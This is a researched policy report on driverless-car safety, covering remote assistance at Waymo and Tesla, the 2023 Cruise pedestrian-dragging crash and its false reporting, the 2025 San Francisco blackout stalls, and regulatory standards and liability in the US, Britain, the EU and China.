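Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A driver doing 65 mph who notices a car stopped on the freeway 100 metres ahead has about 3.4 seconds to avoid it, and a train can't steer around a car stopped on a level crossing. In both places, the software should keep driving to somewhere safer if it can, even with a fault. In a letter to Senator Markey, the truck company Aurora (2026) gives the example of a truck that pulls off the freeway if its request for help goes unanswered.

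A car that stops in front of a fire engine may be safe for its own passengers, but the delay could harm someone waiting for the crew several streets away. Crash statistics would not include that harm.

### Advice and remote control

SAE's J3016 standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice so that it can continue its trip, while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

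Network delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. Suppose video takes a quarter of a second to reach an employee and a command takes a quarter of a second to return. At 30 mph the car travels 6.7 metres in that half-second, not counting the employee's reaction time. With remote assistance, the software can brake for a pedestrian without waiting for anyone. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a comparable limit for advice.

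Advice can still be out of date, so the software has to check it against what the sensors detect now. Waymo describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. This kind of check is good at detecting physical conflicts, but it did not catch the wrong answer about the school bus.

### Waymo's and Tesla's remote staff

The two companies described their arrangements in letters to Markey in February and March 2026.

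| | Waymo | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Answers questions and suggests paths | Gives advice and can change the car's path |
| Direct control | Can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | Can drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Staff on duty | About 70, for just over 3,000 cars | Not disclosed |
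| Typical one-way delay | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | Not disclosed |

Waymo's agents answer requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. The software can reject their suggestions, and it resolves most requests itself before anyone answers. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Only this team can use a 2 mph tool that moves a car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at fixed steering angles. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

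About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that this lengthens the connection delay and that the agents don't need American driving licences. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when an agent takes several seconds to answer. Knowledge of local traffic rules matters more, and Waymo says it trains the agents in them. But the employee who misjudged the school bus was in Michigan, so moving the work to the United States would not prevent such mistakes.

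The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025. Its auditors spent several days at one site, examined training and daily operations, and confirmed that remote staff assisted the cars rather than drove them. They also found that Waymo followed an industry guide to good practice. The audit is useful evidence about routine work, but following procedures well doesn't guarantee enough staff for an emergency.

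Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort, used for example to move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it. An employee can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less.

Tesla's crash reports include three cases in which this went wrong. Two happened in Austin with a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The third involved a Model Y on a dead-end street in Houston in May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), Tesla wrote that the car "entered a grassy slope" while staff were supporting it remotely, and it hit a tree stump.

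Motorhead's later tally lists five such crashes among the service's 43. Tesla says its staff drive remotely only rarely and at low speed, so remote driving must account for a much smaller share of the miles than of the crashes. It is therefore probably far riskier per mile than letting the software drive. Some of that risk comes from the awkward places where staff take over, and nobody outside Tesla knows how often they succeed.

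### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A car can do serious harm even at low speed. A Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street at no more than 7.7 mph.

On the night of 2 October 2023, the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk against her signal on the far side of the junction. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

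| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7.9 before | She enters the crosswalk, and the Cruise car keeps accelerating |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| 0.78 before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The car stops |
| 1.83 after | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
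| Within 5 after | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car could have avoided her altogether by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Its worst mistake was trying to reach a minimal risk condition at the roadside after the impact instead of staying where it was. It did this partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view of her and the software classified the crash as a side impact. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists an error about the car's position as another cause. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

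Pulling over usually makes sense after a minor collision, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked traffic. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. The car moved again after a twentieth of a second, too soon for a remote employee to prevent it. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if they hold up traffic. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision "with or without" confirmation from staff. The software must therefore rule out a trapped person first, but Waymo doesn't explain in its letter how it does this.

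The people involved also failed to respond properly. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called emergency services, although the remote staff had seen the woman on the car's hood. A bystander made the call. Cruise first classified the crash as minor and took two hours to reclassify it as more serious.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging, which was in a part of their video that failed to play. Cruise gave the agency the full video that day but left the dragging out of its written report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement by the federal prosecutor's office in San Francisco. A second report, ten days after the crash, also left it out. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging when the company was briefing regulators and the press.

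California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November 2024, the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and comply with conditions for three years.

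Cruise's omissions also matter for judging other companies, because the crash counts for Waymo and Tesla come from the same kind of federal reports.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

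Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When the software had low confidence that the car could go, it sent a remote agent a request for confirmation, and the car waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced this check "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. The check worked during smaller power cuts, but in this one the number of requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm.

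A modest overload can create long waits. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 100 requests a minute normally arrive, nobody waits long. If a power cut adds another 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one waits more than four minutes. The stopped cars also hold up traffic, which may cause further requests.

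Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, and after more than 96 percent of them the car drove on by itself. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. Its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved cars manually 62 times, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

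*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at the burning substation and near another fire, and one held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

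The power cut stranded Waymo's cars and overloaded the people who were supposed to help move them. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One employee's call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the slow hotline as well, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with traffic lights that have lost power. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product director said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

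This should prevent the same queue, but it also removes a human check. Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. Even if they had made every crossing without help, the zero-event rule would show only that fewer than about one in 2,300 goes wrong, which could still mean three dangerous crossings in another power cut of this size. Some cars had an agent's confirmation, so the evidence for crossing without one is weaker still.

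### Blocking emergency crews

Driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews on ordinary days too. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, KQED reported. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

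In its July letter to the industry, NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to make the problem a priority.

Nobody has published how often driverless cars or human drivers obstruct emergency crews, so these cases don't establish that driverless cars do it more often. But a firefighter can shout at a human driver to move. With an empty Waymo, San Francisco's crews first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and if that fails, one of them has to drive it away. Since July 2026, California has required companies to let emergency crews reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

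### Planning for a whole city

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the car and its remote staff should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. A safety case therefore has to cover the phone network, the number of people on duty and the emergency procedures as well as the driving software. Evidence from normal days is not enough, because requests to remote staff are usually spread out but arrive all at once during a citywide event.

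Better software could make this problem worse. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less often per mile as they improve, and that staffing will change accordingly. If each of the 829 cars in the blackout had sent one request at the same moment, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request would have needed about six minutes to answer them all. If requests on normal days fell by nine-tenths and Waymo cut its staff to match, seven agents would need about an hour to answer the same 829 requests.

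Adding remote staff doesn't help if the cars lose contact with them. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo has four remote centres, so another can take over if one fails, but this doesn't help a car without a signal. A car that loses its signal is designed to find a place to pull over. This is sensible for one car, but after an earthquake hundreds of cars might pull over along the same evacuation route. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in a post for Stanford CIS that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff may need to move them in a particular order.

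San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It also wants the times and places of long stops, which Waymo normally keeps confidential. At a city hearing in March, Waymo would not commit to connecting its software to the fire department's alerts about areas to avoid, but it agreed to discuss the idea. Waymo and Tesla could test their staffing by simulating a citywide blackout, sending the resulting requests to the staff on duty, and publishing how long the cars waited.

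## How safe is safe enough: what regulators and courts require

Regulators and courts differ on how safe a driverless car must be, and on whether the company must prove the car is safe in advance or the authorities must find any problems later. A car with a given crash record can meet one country's standard and fail another's.

### Four standards and the evidence each needs

The simplest standard is that an automated car should be safer than the average human driver, which engineers call "positive risk balance". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually state the standard in terms of deaths, but that it should also cover injuries and use human crash rates from the same operating domain. A company shows that it meets the standard by comparing crash rates, which it can't do until its cars have driven many miles.

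A stricter standard compares the car with a careful and competent driver, one who isn't drunk, tired or distracted. British law already applies this benchmark to human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Since nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers alone, regulators who choose this standard mostly have to judge how the car behaves.

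A third standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which companies such as Waymo try to demonstrate with a safety case. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a car can be safer than the average driver and still fail this standard. Suppose a car rolled through stop signs whenever it judged the junction to be clear, and this prevented enough rear-end collisions to lower the total number of crashes. People would still object to a company programming its cars to break the law, and a pedestrian hit because the software failed to detect them would have a strong claim against the company.

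The last standard is that no group should end up worse off. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would die afterwards, 40 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that the risk a car imposes on someone should depend on how vulnerable they are and whether they chose or agreed to be exposed to it, as a robotaxi passenger has but a pedestrian hasn't.

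Testing this standard takes far more driving, because each group is involved in only a fraction of the crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 12.5 million miles without such a crash, compared with 0.8 million for injury crashes of all kinds. Waymo has driven enough to pass this test for injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but Tesla's driverless fleet has not.

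### RAND's case for early deployment

A strict standard also has a drawback, because people keep dying in crashes with human drivers while companies work to meet it. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated the deaths from such a delay by comparing a policy of selling automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with one of waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

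RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios they examined:

| | Early release | Late release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10 percent better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90 percent safer | By 2035 | Before release |
| Time to reach 80 percent of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
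| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term. This is mainly because people replace their cars slowly, so a 20-year delay in sales also delays the time when most cars on the road are safe.

Most of the benefit comes from later improvement. If automated cars did 80 percent of all driving and stayed only 10 percent safer than humans, they would prevent 8 percent of deaths, or about 3,000 a year at the 2016 level. At 90 percent safer, they would prevent 72 percent, or nearly 27,000. But RAND's model doesn't predict this improvement. Users have to supply the cars' safety over time as an input, along with how far older cars can be upgraded.

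Waymo's record gives mixed support for the assumption that cars improve through wide use. Its injury-crash rate was 80 percent below the human benchmark at 7.1 million miles and 82 percent below at 271.3 million. The benchmarks changed in between, and the fleet moved into new cities, so the software may have improved more than these figures suggest. Still, Waymo achieved most of its advantage with a small fleet. If other companies can do the same, a regulator could require a large improvement without delaying mass use by anything like 20 years.

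Regulators also cannot check a 10 percent threshold in advance. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet would need to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that its death rate is 10 percent lower than human drivers'. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need about 250 years to drive that far. A regulator who approved every car believed to be 10 percent safer would sometimes approve one that was more dangerous than a human driver.

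There is also the question of who bears the early risk. The people whom a mediocre car kills in its first years are not the people whom a better one saves decades later, and many of them never agreed to take part. This objection has some force, but it applies to waiting too, since nobody agrees to be hit by a drunk driver. Kalra accepted a different limit on the argument: a backlash after a bad crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all. She thought the right threshold probably lay between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and states that this did not influence the report.)

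### Who has to prove what, and when

| Place | What the company has to show | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, federal | That the vehicle meets equipment standards, which the company certifies itself | Before sale, with government checks afterwards |
| California | That it qualifies for each permit | Before testing, before removing the driver and before carrying paying passengers |
| Britain | That the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Before authorisation, with a yearly review of the whole fleet |
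| European Union | That the type meets technical rules, or is at least as safe if it needs an exemption | Before sale |

**United States.** Federal standards mostly cover equipment, such as brakes and mirrors, and none of them tests how well software drives. Once a vehicle is on the road, NHTSA has to find a safety defect before it can force a recall. Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall effect on safety in these decisions. Waymo's low injury rate is therefore no defence against a recall if its cars keep passing stopped school buses.

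The Cybercab tests self-certification because it has no steering wheel, and some equipment standards assume that a car has a human driver. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose vehicle also lacks a steering wheel, asked NHTSA for an exemption and received it in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Such an exemption normally limits a manufacturer to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard.

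NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab on 3 September, the day the vehicle began carrying passengers in Austin. The inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain federal safety standards did not apply. Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported in November that the public version of its reply contains no information. The inquiry concerns legal compliance, so even a result in Tesla's favour would be little evidence of how well the Cybercab drives.

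Congress has tried for years to write a national law. The House passed a bill in 2017, but it never took effect. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case and would raise the limit on exempt vehicles to 90,000 a year. In September the government published a national strategy, which the US Department of Transportation describes in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* as a way to put safety first and cut red tape.

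**California.** States decide who may operate driverless cars. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public use, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides. The state can act quickly because a company needs its permission to keep operating. It barred Waymo from freeways six days after three cars entered a closed section of Route 101. By comparison, the school-bus recall came ten weeks after the first known incident.

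**Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, including obeying traffic law, responding safely to emergency services and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

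The department prefers to assess driving behaviour, using a framework adapted from the one driving examiners use. It decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argues that early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that local police data are unreliable, and that crash figures arrive too late to help with the first authorisation.

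These are good reasons not to require a crash rate on the first day, but a driving test is a weak substitute. Software that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles would pass a 13-mile test more than 99 times out of 100. Examiners can infer a lot from a short drive with a human, because people who handle ordinary junctions well usually handle slightly odd ones too. That inference is weaker for software. The government will also use simulations and track tests. It must report on the fleet's performance every year, so a numerical target could be added once the fleet has driven enough miles.

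The consultation closed in September. The principles should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that tracks parliamentary documents, reports that the government expects the full system by late 2027. A planned UN regulation uses the same "competent and careful" standard and would require a safety case and monitoring of cars in service. In June the department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

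In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle or system before the manufacturer can sell it. The Dutch authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of tests. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately.

RDW states that correct use of the system contributes to road safety. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports this. RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, Popa reported, so outsiders can't check the claim. RDW adds that the European and American versions are not comparable. If so, that weakens both the case against the European version based on American investigations and the case for it based on Tesla's American crash figures.

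The Dutch approval is provisional. The other member states have to vote on extending it to the whole EU, and had not done so by early December 2026. Officials discussed the system in May without voting, while Nordic regulators raised questions about speeding and winter driving, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (2026) reports that the committee gave the subject 25 minutes in October. The next chance to vote is 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which uses the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

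EU approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. By October the Netherlands and seven other countries had approved the system nationally, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Germany's transport minister also supports approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026). Sweden has indicated it may vote against approval because of how the system handles speed limits.

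In November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far its software may exceed the speed limit, from 50 percent to 10 percent, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. The change is an improvement, but RDW had originally approved the higher speed, which shows that the strictness of advance approval depends on the authority that grants it.

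The vote matters beyond Tesla because, if it succeeds, EU law requires the Commission to propose matching changes to the general rules for driver assistance, as ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains. ETSC objects that officials would make this decision in private.

**China.** China also requires approval in advance, and it has separate rules for supervised and driverless cars. In April 2025 the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving", and in September it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that includes checks on the driver's attention. That December it approved the first two Level 3 cars, for specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Driverless taxis depend largely on city permits. Shenzhen's 2022 rules make the owner or manager of a driverless car pay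 for the harm it causes, but let them recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was responsible.

### Benavides v. Tesla: sharing fault with a driver

Courts usually become involved after someone has been hurt, and they decide who pays. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

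McGee was legally the driver, and Tesla argued that he had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami still found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The $43 million is Tesla's share of the victims' losses, which implies total losses of about $130 million. Only Tesla has to pay the punitive damages, which are meant as punishment.

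Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The effect of that limit depends partly on which compensation figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's $43 million share is $129 million, which would cut Tesla's total from $243 million to about $172 million. Three times the full $130 million is well above the punitive damages the jury awarded, so the limit would not reduce them.

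The verdict shows that a manufacturer can share the blame even when a driver has plainly failed to supervise. The jury wasn't asked to decide whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous on average. Most such cases end without a verdict. ETSC reported that Tesla settled one over a woman who died in 2023 after a car using FSD struck her.

### Liability without a driver

If the same crash involved a driverless taxi, there would be no driver to bear 67 percent of the blame, as McGee did. Unless someone else was at fault, the companies behind the car would owe the full $130 million in compensation. Waymo and Tesla each develop the software and run the service, so a victim would not need to work out whether the developer or the operator was to blame. Assigning blame is harder when different companies build the car, write the software and operate the fleet.

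American law offers victims two main routes. In a product-liability claim, they have to show that the car was defective, which may require experts to examine the software and its training. In a negligence claim, they have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. A product-liability claim over a $5,000 dent would cost more than the damage. Claims would be much simpler if courts judged the car's conduct as they judge a person's, for example by asking whether it ran a red light. States differ in how they handle traffic offences by automated cars. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, and since July 2026 California's police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.

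Britain assigns responsibility more clearly. Under a 2018 law, if an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act makes an authorised company answerable for how the car drives. A person who could be asked to take over is immune from most driving offences while the system is in control. In the EU, a new product-liability directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, which should help people who can't inspect a neural network.

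Clear liability gives companies a reason to prevent crashes, but it works poorly for harm that nobody can trace or put a price on, so regulators still need their own data. For example, a family may never know that a stalled robotaxi delayed their ambulance.

### Compulsory mileage reporting

The most modest proposal for better evidence is to require every company to report how many miles its cars drive. Smart Cities Dive reported that IIHS warned its results for Waymo may not apply to other robotaxi companies, which release little or no mileage data. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, wants the cars judged on consistent data from millions of miles rather than on a single viral video, which is possible only if the companies publish their mileage.

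NHTSA declined in May 2026 to require companies to report their monthly mileage, a month before Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked for it. Waymo's co-chief executive has called on other companies to release more data, while Tesla has kept many details of its crashes and cars confidential. Companies have a fair claim to protect details of how their software works, but monthly mileage reveals the size of a fleet, which competitors can already estimate from registrations and sightings.

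A useful rule would require companies to report driverless and supervised miles separately, broken down by city, road type, time of day and software version. A single total would not be enough, because it can be ambiguous, like Tesla's count of 10 million "autonomous" miles. Companies already have the detailed figures in their cars' logs, so reporting them would take little work. NHTSA could then calculate each fleet's crash rate and notice when an update raised it.
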